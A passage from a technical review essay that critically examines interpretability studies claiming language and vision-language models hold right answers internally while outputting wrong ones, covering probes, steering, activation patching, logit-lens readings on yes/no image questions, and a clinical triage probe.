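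It is tempting to conclude that the model used about a fifth of what it knew, but the two numbers don't support that. The probe's figure covers only errors, where the values may no longer be equally likely, so Karim and colleagues call it a proxy. Both numbers are also minimums, and a low minimum doesn't show that the true amount is low. A model that always answers "12" when the manual lists 18 months and "18" when it lists 12 has an accuracy of zero, yet its output fully determines the right answer. (In the actual task, the competing value probably reveals little about the right one, so the used information may well be small, but the bound does not establish it.)

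A deeper problem with the definition of available information is that it gives the same value however well or badly the model answers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for almost every setting of a transformer's parameters, different prompts produce different final states at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Since the prompt determines the right value, the final state determines it too. The available information is therefore always the full 3.91 nats, and routing efficiency measures only how informative the output is.

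For the same reason, longer filler can't reduce the available information in this sense, although Karim and colleagues suggest it does. But it can make the value harder to extract. When the filler grew from 256 to 512 tokens, the probe's accuracy on errors fell from 73.9% to 39.0%. The relevant test is therefore whether a simple probe can read the value, and the probe's accuracy has to be compared with a suitable baseline.

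### Fifty candidates, but only two or three stated values

The 2% expected from guessing among 50 candidates is too low a baseline for the 73.9% result. In the first task, the prompt binds only two values and the other 48 candidates are there just for scoring, so a probe that merely recognised the two bound words could be right half the time. The second task binds three values, so such a probe could be right a third of the time.

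| Task | Filler tokens | Probe accuracy on wrong-candidate errors | Guessing among the bound values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, one value each | 256 | 73.9% | 50% |
| Two keys, one value each | 512 | 39.0% | 50% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 35.4% | 33% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 12.4% | 33% |

Only one of the four results clearly beats this baseline, and it has a simple alternative explanation. The question is always about KEY1, whose value comes first and is rare, while the competing value recurs in the filler. A probe could learn to name the unrepeated bound value without reading any link between key and value. It could also use the model's upcoming output, which the final-layer state encodes. When the model is about to answer "banana", the only other bound value is the right one. Because the question never changes, we can't distinguish these possibilities from a readable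 binding.

Karim and colleagues also patched activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in their filler. One prompt had random filler, and the other repeated the competing value and led to an error. Copying a late attention module's output from the random-filler run into the failed run recovered up to 18% of the right answer's lead over its competitor in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 36% in Gemma-2-2B-it. Copying the last MLP's output moved Qwen and Gemma further from the right answer, by 20% and 19%. They conclude that late attention restores the right binding and late MLPs corrupt it.

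The MLP result suggests that Qwen's last MLP was countering the errors rather than causing them. If it had caused them, replacing its output with that from the successful run should have increased the right answer's lead. The replacement instead reduced the lead by 3.3 logits, so the last MLP had favoured the right answer more in the failed run than in the successful one. The counterweights described by Ahmad and colleagues behave this way, opposing whichever answer is ahead. In Llama, the last MLP's effect was slightly positive. Because attention modules fetch content from earlier positions, their positive effects would also fit a locating failure in which the heads attended to the repeated "banana" instead of the single "apple". Copying only the attention weights could show whether they did.

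Restating the right binding every 128 tokens had the largest effect. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the first task from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400. But the restatements make the answer easier both to find and to use, as a second copy of the evidence does in a long document, so the gain is consistent with either kind of failure. The experimenter also has to know which binding to restate.

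Karim and colleagues describe two controls, an irrelevant restatement in the same format and a restatement with the wrong value, but report results for neither. In a more natural task with notes and answer options, restating the binding raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 33% to 100% even with no filler. Distance can't have caused those errors, so restating the answer evidently fixes other problems too.

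### A stricter test of readability

In *Legible Failures* (2026), Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari designed a task that avoids the weak baseline. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds 64 random tokens and asks which action word goes with one of the nouns. The model and the probe both choose among 25 action words, so blind guessing gives 4%, but the paper compares results with 1/8, or 12.5%, the chance of guessing correctly among the eight action words in the prompt. (Ruling out the model's wrong answer, when it is one of the eight, would raise this to 1/7.) The pairs are new in every prompt, so a probe can't succeed by recalling facts from training.

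For each run, they split 600 trials into three equal parts. They trained a probe for every layer on the first part, chose the layer with the best probe on the second, retrained that layer's probe on both parts, and measured its accuracy only on the third. Choosing the layer on the test trials would inflate the result. If the true accuracy were 20% at each of 30 layers and the test contained 100 errors, chance alone could raise the best layer's measured accuracy to about 28%, assuming the layers vary independently. In practice neighbouring layers are similar, so the inflation would be smaller.

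Measuring the probe's accuracy only on trials the model gets wrong avoids the problem of comparing averages in the document experiment by Lu and colleagues. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, each with three random seeds. Two models made too few errors to measure. In the other 14, the probe's accuracy on errors exceeded the baseline by an average of 19.6 points, with a 95% interval of 10.1 to 29.6. The median accuracy was 29%, and the highest was 65%, for OPT-1.3B. Two of the 14 models fell below the baseline.

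A probe could still do well through a shortcut such as favouring the most recent action word. To test this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list of pairs the same and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe whose output doesn't depend on the question gives the same answer all eight times and is right once. The actual probes beat 1/8 by an average of 37.1 percentage points, so they read something that depends on the question. In a separate replication with four pairs and no filler, changing the noun made the probes output the new noun's task in 73 to 87% of cases and the old noun's task in only 10 to 13%.

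This query-swap control covers all trials, including those the model answers correctly, so it doesn't directly show that the probe follows the question when the model is wrong. For some models, the overall figures imply that it often does. Pythia-1.4B answers 25.9% of the questions correctly, and its probe follows the swapped question in 71.4% of cases. Even if the probe is right whenever the model is, the remaining 45.5 points must come from the 74.1% of questions that the model gets wrong, so the probe follows the question on at least 61% of those. This assumes that the model is equally accurate on the swapped questions. The same calculation gives no useful lower bound for Qwen2.5-7B, which answers 57.1% correctly while its probe follows the question in 51.5% of cases. Reporting the control separately for errors would show directly how often the probe follows the question when the model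 is wrong.

### Steering towards the probe's own reading

Next, Ravulapalli and colleagues tested whether the probe's reading could correct the output. For each action word c, they computed the average hidden state μ_c over training trials in which c was the right answer. When the model was about to output e but the probe read ĉ, they changed the state at the last token of the question to

h + α‖h‖ · (μ_ĉ − μ_e) / ‖μ_ĉ − μ_e‖,

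with α = 0.5, so the push was half as long as the state itself. The remaining layers then ran as usual. When the probe and the output agree, the two averages are the same and nothing changes. The method never consults the answer key, and the experimenters applied it to right and wrong answers alike.

These runs used six pairs, so the baseline is 1/6, and 256 tokens of filler resembling code. The table gives percentages. The three middle columns show the share of the model's errors that became right answers when the experimenters steered towards the probe's reading, the same distance in a random direction, or towards the known right answer (the gold-target control).

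| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repaired: probe's reading | Repaired: random | Repaired: gold target | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 67 | 8 | 94 | 93 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3 | 69.3 | 65 | 7 | 88 | 79 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 63 | 3 | 96 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 29 | 6 | 54 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 | 41.5 | 31 | 5 | 94 | 64 |
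| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 86 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 90.7 | 38 | 4 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 52 | 18 | 100 | 94 |

Steering raised accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 points (interval 6.6 to 28.0). This gain already accounts for the answers that steering spoiled. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering made 36% of the right answers wrong, but accuracy still rose by 9.5 points. The direction of steering matters, since random pushes repaired only 2 to 18% of the errors.

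The gold-target control shows what limits the method in each model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering towards the right answer repairs 94 of 100 errors, but steering towards the probe's reading repairs only 31. The site works, and the probe misreads. In DeepSeek-Coder, even the right target repairs only 18 of 100, so no probe could achieve much at that layer. Qwen2.5-7B has both problems. Its gold target leaves 46 of 100 errors unrepaired, and the probe's misreadings cost another 25. (The gold target never harms a right answer, but only because the push is then zero.)

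A high gold-target score does not show that the model holds the right answer. In a follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) ran the same interventions on saved versions of Pythia-1.4B from different points in training. After 8,000 steps, steering towards the gold target repaired 239 of 298 errors, while steering towards the probe's reading repaired 56 and a random direction repaired 12. At the end of training, they repaired 241, 174 and 21 of 271 errors, respectively. So steering at this site could write the right answer into the output long before the probe's reading was much use. At 8,000 steps, steering towards the probe's reading slightly lowered overall accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%.

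### What the repair establishes

Of the experiments discussed so far, this is the best positive causal evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while its hidden state contains a usable right one. Karim and colleagues had to supply the right binding themselves, and the intervention by Zhu and colleagues that corrected most errors required knowing which document was relevant. Here the target comes from the model's own hidden state on each trial, and a random push of equal length has far less effect. Ravulapalli and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which steering failed to correct invented facts and errors on a clinical task.

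Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that the output can be corrected than that the network uses the value the probe reads. The probe reads a value and the push writes it into the output. The same method would work on the two-coordinate state in the first section, even though that network never uses the coordinate that holds the answer. Steering at the last token also does not change the pairs stored earlier in the prompt, so it changes the answer without changing the binding.

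In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution. They fitted directions for whether an entity in a sentence acts or is acted upon, within a small part of the residual stream that can be translated into words. Steering along these directions shifted which entity two of the three models named as the actor. But it did not change which entity the models linked to which role any more than steering along control directions of the same strength did.

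Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps could test more directly whether the model uses the binding. On a trial the model gets wrong, an experimenter could swap the tags of the right value and a third value. If the probe's reading changed but the output did not, the model would have formed the binding and carried it to the answer position without using it. If neither changed, the probe would be reading something other than the tags.

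The right answer may also affect the output scores even when the model gets the answer wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example that can be adapted to the manual. Suppose "12" always has a logit of 0, while "18" has −1 if the manual lists 18 months and −2 if it lists 12. The model always answers "12", and a probe could be right on every error. But the logits contain the same information, since the logit of "18" depends on what the manual lists. The evidence raised the right answer's score, but not enough to change the output. Describing this as "the model knows but misreports" would be misleading, because the model just has a strong prior for "12".

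They tested this on 193 errors by Pythia-1.4B, training one decoder on the final state and another on the candidate logits. They found no detectable advantage for the state, but the test was weak because the state decoder was right on 14.0% of the errors and the logit decoder on 18.1%, both close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six stated values. Other results are consistent with this finding. On Python programs where a model has to track a variable, probes read the right value on errors but did no better than the model's own logits in any of six models. In the original study, comparing the probe's reading with the output flagged errors better than the model's confidence did, by 0.079 in AUROC. Its advantage over the output's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, was only 0.025, with an interval that includes zero.

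### Where the right answer stays unreadable

At the median accuracy of 29%, the probe misses the right answer in 71% of a model's errors. In some of these, the value may be present but not readable by a linear probe, and in others the model may have failed to locate it. The right answer was readable more often in models that did better at the task, but the two best models, at 97.9% and 94.3% accuracy, made too few errors to include. The task is also artificial, with random filler and one-word answers, and no one has yet shown the same result for a model working on real documents or code.

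How many errors steering repairs depends heavily on where it is applied. In the separate replication, which used a fixed site rather than one tuned for each model, steering towards the probe's reading repaired 25 to 59% of the errors in four Pythia models, compared with 7 to 14% for random directions. In four small models from other families, it repaired at most 19%. Even steering towards the gold target repaired only 13 to 38% in those four models, so the fixed site was a poor choice for them.

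Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no push. Just before the question, they inserted the binding that the probe had read. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models, while inserting a wrong binding in the same format lowered it by 9.6. These insertions did not rely on an answer key, unlike the restatements by Karim and colleagues. The largest gain is puzzling because DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rose from 27.9% to 68.7%, although in the main experiment the probe had read the right value on only 13.8% of that model's errors. The probes in the two experiments must have differed considerably, and the records of individual trials no longer exist.

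The effect almost disappears when a later line overwrites a binding. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe then read the right value on 30.7% of the errors, close to the rate for guessing among the stated values. The figure was 28.4% for bindings that hold only within a marked part of the prompt. Stating the overwriting rule in the prompt did not help the model. In the task by Karim and colleagues where one key receives three values, probe accuracy was similarly close to chance, at 35.4% compared with 33% for guessing. Such updates are common in real documents and programs.

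## Yes/no questions about images: testing a mid-network answer by patching

Steering can correct an output without showing that the network would have used the same information on its own. Patching can test this more directly. Zhang (2026) applied it in *Encoded but Disconnected* to three vision-language models that answer yes/no questions about photographs: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

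The questions come from POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models report objects that are not there ("Is there a chair in the image?"). Zhang used its adversarial version, in which the absent objects often occur together with objects in the image. Zhang took 200 wrong answers from each model and applied the logit lens at the last text token. An error counted as containing the right answer if that answer was the lens's top token in at least one layer of a mid-network window (layers 12 to 24 of 32 for LLaVA, 10 to 21 of 28 for Qwen, and 6 to 26 of 28 for InternVL3). By this measure, 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's contained the right answer.

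Zhang patched the middle layers to test whether the models use their mid-network answer, and concluded that they do not. Without that test, the mid-network answer would look like strong support for the knows-but-misreports diagnosis.

### Three classes of error

Zhang sorts errors by whether the right answer appears in the window and whether the output matches the model's prior, the answer it favours by default. Zhang gives this prior as "yes" for LLaVA and "no" for the other two models. A wrong output that matches the prior is a Prior-Override error, whatever the middle layers contain. A wrong output that goes against the prior is Encoded-but-Disconnected if the right answer appears in the window and a Perception Failure if it does not.

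| Model | Prior | Perception Failure | Encoded-but-Disconnected | Prior-Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | yes | 0 | 148 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | no | 24 | 18 | 158 |
| InternVL3-8B | no | 100 | 16 | 84 |

With only two possible answers, these categories mostly reflect which answer the model gave. All 148 of LLaVA's Encoded-but-Disconnected errors are wrong "no" answers, and so are all 158 of Qwen's Prior-Override errors. Saying "no" about an object that is in the picture is therefore classified as Encoded-but-Disconnected in LLaVA but as Prior-Override in Qwen. The assigned priors are also puzzling, because LLaVA is assigned a prior that favours "yes" but mostly errs by saying "no".

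Zhang also trained a classifier to recognise the three classes from the models' internal scores. For Qwen, it was right on 68.0% of the errors, worse than the 79% from always naming the largest class.

### Copying a state from another picture

For the patching test, Zhang paired each error with another picture and question that the model had answered correctly (the donor). Zhang copied the donor's residual stream at one layer and one position (the first token, the last image token or the last text token) into the failed run, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the output changed to the right answer. Even the best combination of layer and position corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA, 0 of 44 in Qwen and 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the answer in the middle layers accompanies the errors but does not causally influence the output, perhaps because later layers use it only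 under certain conditions.

The choice of donor undermines this conclusion. Zhang used only donors whose true answer differed from that of the failed question, so that a donor could not correct the failure just by transferring its own answer. If, for example, the picture shows a chair and the model says "no", the donor's true answer must be "no". Because the model answered the donor question correctly, the donor's state also leads to "no". The model will therefore say "no" again whether the copied state fully controls the output or has no influence on it.

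| Donor for an error where "yes" is right and the model says "no" | Donor's output | Output if the copied state controls the answer | Output if it has no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer "no", answered correctly (Zhang's rule) | no | no | no |
| True answer "yes", answered correctly | yes | yes | no |

Zhang's test therefore cannot distinguish a state that affects the model's answer from one that doesn't. Under the same rule, even copying the final state, from which the model directly computes its output, would correct no errors. Using a donor with the same true answer as the failed question would allow the test to make this distinction.

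Such a donor has the weakness that Zhang wanted to avoid. If the donor's "yes" takes over, that shows the state at that layer can carry an answer, but not that the "yes" in the failed run had any influence. To test that, the experimenter could use the failed run as the donor and patch its middle-layer state, which the lens reads as "yes", into a run where the model correctly says "no" and the lens reads "no" at the same layer. If the output changed to "yes", the mid-network answer would be usable, and something in the later layers of the failed run must have prevented its use.

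Patching the first token, one of the three positions, could not have had an effect with any donor. In these models, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's state depends on that token alone. If all prompts start with the same token, as chat prompts normally do, copying its state from one run to another changes nothing.

Zhang also patched single attention heads and reports that none of 12,600 runs for Qwen corrected an error. The paper calculates this number by multiplying 21 layers, three positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs, but the product is 100,800, and Qwen's window has only 12 layers. An appendix also mentions one combination that corrected 1 error in 50. The donor rule is the bigger problem because it would make even 100,800 runs without a correction uninformative.

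### Do the middle layers simply favour "yes"?

The lens reading may depend little on the picture. Zhang reports that the right answer appears in the middle layers for 95 to 100% of wrong "no" answers but for under 5% of wrong "yes" answers. Since the right answer is "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second, we would expect both figures if the middle layers favoured "yes" for every picture.

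LLaVA's counts fit this explanation almost exactly. The lens shows the right answer in 149 of the model's 200 errors, and 148 of the 200 are wrong "no" answers. If the lens shows "yes" in all 148, it shows "no" in only one of the 52 wrong "yes" answers.

The other two models fit less well, and their counts contradict the figure of under 5%. Qwen's rate of 91.0% corresponds to 182 errors, but only 158 of its errors are wrong "no" answers, so at least 24 of its 42 wrong "yes" answers must have had "no" as the top token somewhere in the window. For InternVL3, the same calculation gives at least 53 of 116. A constant lean towards "yes" can't produce these cases, but the lenient criterion might, because the right answer only has to be the top token at one layer, and InternVL3's window covers 21 of its 28 layers. If the top token switches between "yes" and "no" within the window, the right answer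 counts as present whichever it is. Counting how often the wrong answer appears in the same window when the model answers correctly could test this.

A lean towards "yes" would also explain Zhang's most impressive repair. For LLaVA, Zhang added the lens reading at layer 12 to the final logits,

z_final + α · W_U φ(h_12),

where φ is the rescaling step before the output and α is 1. This corrected 122 of 142 Encoded-but-Disconnected errors, or 85.9%. (The class sizes differ slightly from those above because the repair run used another window.) It also corrected 6 of 7 Perception Failures, in which the right answer supposedly never appeared, and none of the 51 Prior-Override errors. In LLaVA, every error in the two classes that responded is a wrong "no", and every Prior-Override error is a wrong "yes". Suppose layer 12 favours "yes" by 2 logits for every picture. Adding its logits then corrects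 every wrong "no" that led by less than 2 and can never correct a wrong "yes". With α = 2, the method corrected all the wrong "no" answers and still none of the wrong "yes" answers.

Such a push would also make correct "no" answers wrong. Zhang acknowledges that applying one intervention to the whole benchmark doesn't raise accuracy, and that the repair is not specific to Encoded-but-Disconnected errors. A simple control would be to add the same constant to the "yes" logit for every question. If that repaired as many errors as the intervention, the reading at layer 12 would contribute nothing specific to the image.

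For Qwen and InternVL3, Zhang instead added an instruction to say "yes" when in doubt. This corrected 50 of 247 wrong "no" answers and 2 of 153 wrong "yes" answers, and the instruction's push toward "yes" is again enough to explain the result. Vision-language models have a general tendency to say "yes", which *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) traces to superfluous attention that late layers give to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question.

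### When a part has more effect than the whole

Zhang found one exception to the null result. In InternVL3, copying the output of a single head in layer 20 corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. But the donors in these pairs all led to the wrong answer, so the head can't have passed on a right answer from the donor. In the second sample, replacing the head's output with a random vector of the same length corrected 7 errors, and replacing it with zeros corrected 5. Copying a neighbouring head's output corrected none. The head gives 96% of its attention to its own position and 0.3% to the picture. Disturbing this head probably changes answers that were nearly undecided, though copying the real output may correct somewhat more errors than random noise does (p = 0.056).

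Copying the entire state at the same layer, which includes this head's output, had almost no effect. Patching part of the state can have a larger effect than patching all of it if the partial patch activates a path that the network does not otherwise use, as the diagonal patch did in the two-coordinate example.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They trained a direction in the hidden units of one MLP to reverse the model's preference. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the right name's lead in logits, while patching all the hidden units of that MLP increased the lead by 8%. The MLP's output matrix maps part of the direction to zero, so patching that part alone has no effect. Yet when they deleted that part, patching along the rest removed only 13.5% of the lead. Many such directions can exist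 because the MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so its output matrix maps at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions to zero.

When they instead trained a direction in the residual stream, it passed the test. It removed 140.7% of the lead, so the model on average preferred the wrong name, and it still removed 127.5% after they deleted the corresponding part. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion. Zhang's whole-state patches avoid it because they don't use a direction trained to produce an effect. The greater risk in that experiment is overlooking an effect that exists.

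### When a patch changes nothing

A patch can shift the output a good deal without changing the answer. Patching the illusory direction in GPT-2 small removed almost half of the right name's lead but changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases. Zhang counts only changed answers, so a patch that cuts the lead of "no" over "yes" from 2 logits to 1 would not be counted. Reporting the logits could even have made the donor design work. If the copied state controls the output, the lead of "no" should move to its value in the donor's run. The lead should stay where it was if the model does not use the state.

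After an experimenter replaces the state at the last text token, later heads can also restore what the patch removed, because they still read from the image tokens of the original picture. Heimersheim and Nanda note that copying clean activations into a failed run typically has low sensitivity, and that prompts differing in only one respect increase sensitivity. Zhang's pairs differed in both photograph and question. A better pair would have been a photograph of a room with a chair and the same photograph with the chair edited out.

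Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used such closely matched pairs with three language models. They reworded 677 grade-school maths problems without changing their meaning, either by swapping names or writing "$5" as "5 dollars". For each model, they took 60 problems that it solved only in the original wording and copied hidden states from the original run into the reworded one, one layer at a time. Both wordings have the same right answer, so a working patch should correct the error. In a separate test, they deleted the output of one MLP at a time.

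| Model | Right answers lost through rewording (share of all pairs) | Errors corrected by patching | Errors corrected by deleting one MLP's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 (72%) | 46 of 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 (5%) | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 (0%) | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that Llama-3's failures have a specific location in the network, while those of Mistral and Qwen are spread out. But deleting a single MLP's output corrected almost half of Qwen's errors, so an intervention at one site can change these answers. The null result depends on the method. (Deletion has its own weakness, because trying every layer gives each error 28 or 32 chances to turn into a right answer by accident.)

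The patch may also not have worked as intended. If the patched tokens were the reworded ones, copying their states at the first layer should have nearly restored the original prompt, and all three models should have recovered most of their answers. One possible cause is that "$5" and "5 dollars" split into different numbers of tokens, so the later positions of the two prompts don't line up.

A similar problem affects *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026). Marín appended either the right or a wrong one-token answer to the same question and compared the hidden states at that token. Copying the state from the right run into the wrong one had an average effect of about zero at every depth in LLaMA-2 13B and no consistent effect in Mistral 7B. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was about 1 at every layer, and 1.38 for one group of questions, but Marín excluded this model because of a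 suspected fault in the code. For the other two models, Marín says the null result can't distinguish a mechanism spread over many layers from a local one that the method missed.

However, recovery in this design should be exactly 1 at every layer. The two prompts differ only in their last token, and the earlier tokens' states do not depend on it. Replacing the last token's state at any layer therefore gives the remaining layers the same input as in the right run. StableLM came closest to this expected result, although the 1.38 shows that something was wrong there too. If Marín patched the appended token, as the description implies, the zeros in the other two models point to a fault in the patch and are not evidence about how the models process facts.

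A null result from patching is worth little unless the same code also produces an effect where one must occur.

### How models weigh a picture against a prior

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, built such a check into their experiments on eleven open vision-language models with eight architectures. Like Vo and colleagues, they used pictures that contradict expectations. In one, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder, and the model has to complete a statement about what is there. They used a picture with a model only if the model gave the expected answer, here "parrot", without any picture. The margin is the logit of "eagle" minus the logit of "parrot". On their main set, with about 400 valid pictures per model, the models favored the pictured answer in 64 to 82% of cases.

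They first measured how the clarity of the picture and the strength of the prior affect the outcome, with the formula

log-odds(picture wins) = a · log τ − b · π + c.

Here τ measures the picture's clarity, which falls as the experimenters add blur or noise, and π is how far the expected answer leads when the model isn't shown the picture. Both weights were reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models. For LLaVA-1.5, b is 0.22, so a prior one logit stronger lowers the odds that the model's answer follows the picture by about 20%. The two effects are additive, with no detectable interaction. But together they explain only 3 to 10% of the variation between cases, so they are little help in predicting any single answer.

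Editing the pictures showed that the contradicting object matters most. Blurring the object alone lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, while greying out an equal area elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13. When the whole picture was heavily blurred, restoring only the object raised the picture's win rate by 10 to 35 points. On clear pictures, sharpening the object or raising its contrast did not help in any of the nine models tested, contrary to what Vankadaru and DuTell predicted. (Of the 19 predictions they fixed in advance, two held in every model and seven failed.) So most errors on clear pictures don't seem to happen because the object is hard to see.

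To trace the evidence through the network, they patched in states from a grey copy of the same picture, which weakens the evidence and changes little else. Greying the picture lowers the margin, and they measured how much of that drop each patch reproduced. Patching the image tokens in the first layers has to reproduce all of it, because all the model's later information about the picture comes from those tokens, and it did in all eleven models. In later layers, the effect moved from the image tokens to the answer position, and the two became equally important at 53 to 74% of the network's depth. The table shows this for LLaVA-1.5.

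| Layer | Share of the drop from patching the image tokens | Share from patching the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 13 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 24 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 31 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Zhang's mid-network answer in LLaVA-1.5 is strongest at layers 12 and 13, where the answer position carries only 2 to 3% of the picture's effect. If yes/no questions take a similar route, almost nothing the lens decodes there can come from the picture. In Qwen2.5-VL, Zhang's signal peaks at layers 10 to 17, and patching the answer position in layers 8 to 15 reproduced only 4 to 9% of the drop. Zhang may therefore be right that the mid-network answer does not influence the output, but the reason would be that the evidence had not yet reached the answer position, not that the model had computed the right answer and then failed to use it.

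Vankadaru and DuTell also tested donors that give a different answer. They used a second set of pictures that shows each scene in two versions, one that fits the prior and one that contradicts it. In cases where LLaVA-1.5 had answered from the contradicting picture, they replaced its states at the answer position with those from its run on the fitting picture. This reversed 8% of the answers when they patched layers 12 to 15, 29% for layers 16 to 19, 60% for layers 20 to 23, and 93% for the last four layers. Patching can therefore change these models' answers when the donor's answer differs from the model's own. The results also suggest that patching layer 12 alone would have changed few answers even with such a donor.

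Next, they looked for the attention heads that write the answer supported by the picture into the output. They selected 20 heads per model on half of the pictures and tested them on the other half. In seven of the eight architectures, replacing these heads' outputs with their averages reversed the answer in 4 to 25% of the cases where the model had followed the picture over the prior, usually far more than replacing random heads from the same layers did. In nine models, tripling the outputs' deviation from their averages reversed the answer in 12 to 33% of the cases where the model had followed the prior.

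Those reversals are the best evidence here for use failures. The evidence had reached the heads, but what they wrote was too weak to outweigh the prior, as with the toy head that attended to "18" while the model answered "12". In the other two thirds or more of the cases, the heads may have picked up too little from the picture, or the prior may have been too strong even for a tripled signal. Amplifying the heads works less well as a general correction. On the second set of pictures, it beat amplifying random heads in only five of nine models, and it changed more of the answers that already followed the picture than the experimenters' preset limit allowed.

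The evidence took the same route when the picture agreed with the prior, and disabling the heads lowered the margin by a similar amount. This makes it less likely that a special mechanism recognises the right answer and then suppresses it. The prior and the picture seem to compete simply by adding to the scores of different answers.

Vankadaru and DuTell finally tested yes/no questions about ordinary photographs, where each question comes with two photographs that have opposite answers. They used cases where the photograph contradicts the answer the model gives without it, which for these questions is mostly a default "yes" or "no". With the logit lens at layer 19, they measured how much higher the right answer scored than the wrong one and used this difference to predict whether the model would answer correctly. For LLaVA-NeXT, the AUROC was only 0.55. Subtracting the median difference between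 "yes" and "no" across all questions raised it to 0.88, so the raw reading included a constant bias toward one answer, regardless of the photograph. Zhang's lens readings do not include this correction.

In LLaVA-1.5, one of Zhang's models, the same step raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.98. So the right answer's lead at layer 19 was almost always smaller when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. If the model had represented the right answer at that layer but failed to output it, the lead should often have been just as large when it answered wrongly.

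## Clinical triage and multiple-choice questions: accurate probes, uneven correction

The best corrections so far came from short artificial lists. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a practical task, clinical triage, in which a model has to identify patient messages that describe a hazard. A probe separated hazards from harmless messages almost perfectly, but the model's replies caught fewer than half of the hazards, and none of four methods corrected more than a quarter of the missed ones. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) had more success with a probe-based correction, which raised accuracy by up to 17 points on some tests. Both teams describe the errors as a failure to use knowledge that the model has. Whether that is right depends on what their probes learned from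 the training labels.

### A probe for clinical hazards

The triage test has 400 short texts. A physician wrote 200 of them, 132 with a hazard (such as a drug interaction or an overdose) and 68 without. The other 200 are real messages about patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 contain a hazard. Three physicians agreed on the labels. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote a free-text reply to each text. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". By this count, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards and raised 40 false alarms on the 256 harmless texts.

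Basu and colleagues then averaged the hidden states over all input tokens and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the physicians' label. The best probe, at layer 23 of 28, had an AUROC of 0.982 on held-out texts. They subtracted the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards it detected (0.451), from this AUROC and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

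The subtraction mixes two different quantities. AUROC measures how well a score ranks hazards above harmless texts, whatever the threshold for raising an alarm, whereas sensitivity depends on that threshold. A model that ranked all the texts perfectly but raised the alarm only for the most urgent tenth of the hazards would have an AUROC of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.1. A model that raised the alarm for every text would have a sensitivity of 1 even if it couldn't tell hazards from harmless texts.

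We can compare the replies with the probe on one scale by treating each reply as a score with two values, alarm and no alarm. The AUROC of a two-valued score is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of harmless texts without an alarm), which here is (0.451 + 0.844)/2, or 0.65. This is 33 points below the probe's AUROC. The gap in accuracy is 26 points, with 96% for the probe and 70% for the replies.

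Much of the remaining gap comes from the phrase list. The prompt says that a care coordinator has shared the message, so a natural reply refers to the patient in the third person. "Contact the patient's healthcare provider" recommends the right action but does not match the listed phrase "contact your provider". A refined list raises the sensitivity from 0.451 to 0.729, so about 40 of the 79 supposedly missed hazards had a suitable reply. Some of the other 39 may have had one too. For instance, the hazards include 21 privacy cases, where a good reply need not mention a doctor or an emergency.

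### What the source of a text gives away

Hazards make up 66% of the physician's texts but only 6% of the real messages. The two kinds of text probably differ in style, so a probe could do well just by recognising where a text came from. A score that uses no medical information could give 1 to every physician-written text and 0 to every real message. If we draw one hazard and one harmless text at random, the hazard is physician-written with probability 132/144, or 0.917, and the harmless text is a real message with probability 188/256, or 0.734. Both are true in 0.673 of the draws, so the score ranks those pairs correctly. In another 0.305, both texts have the same source, and a tie counts as half. The score's AUROC is therefore 0.673 + 0.152, or about 0.83.

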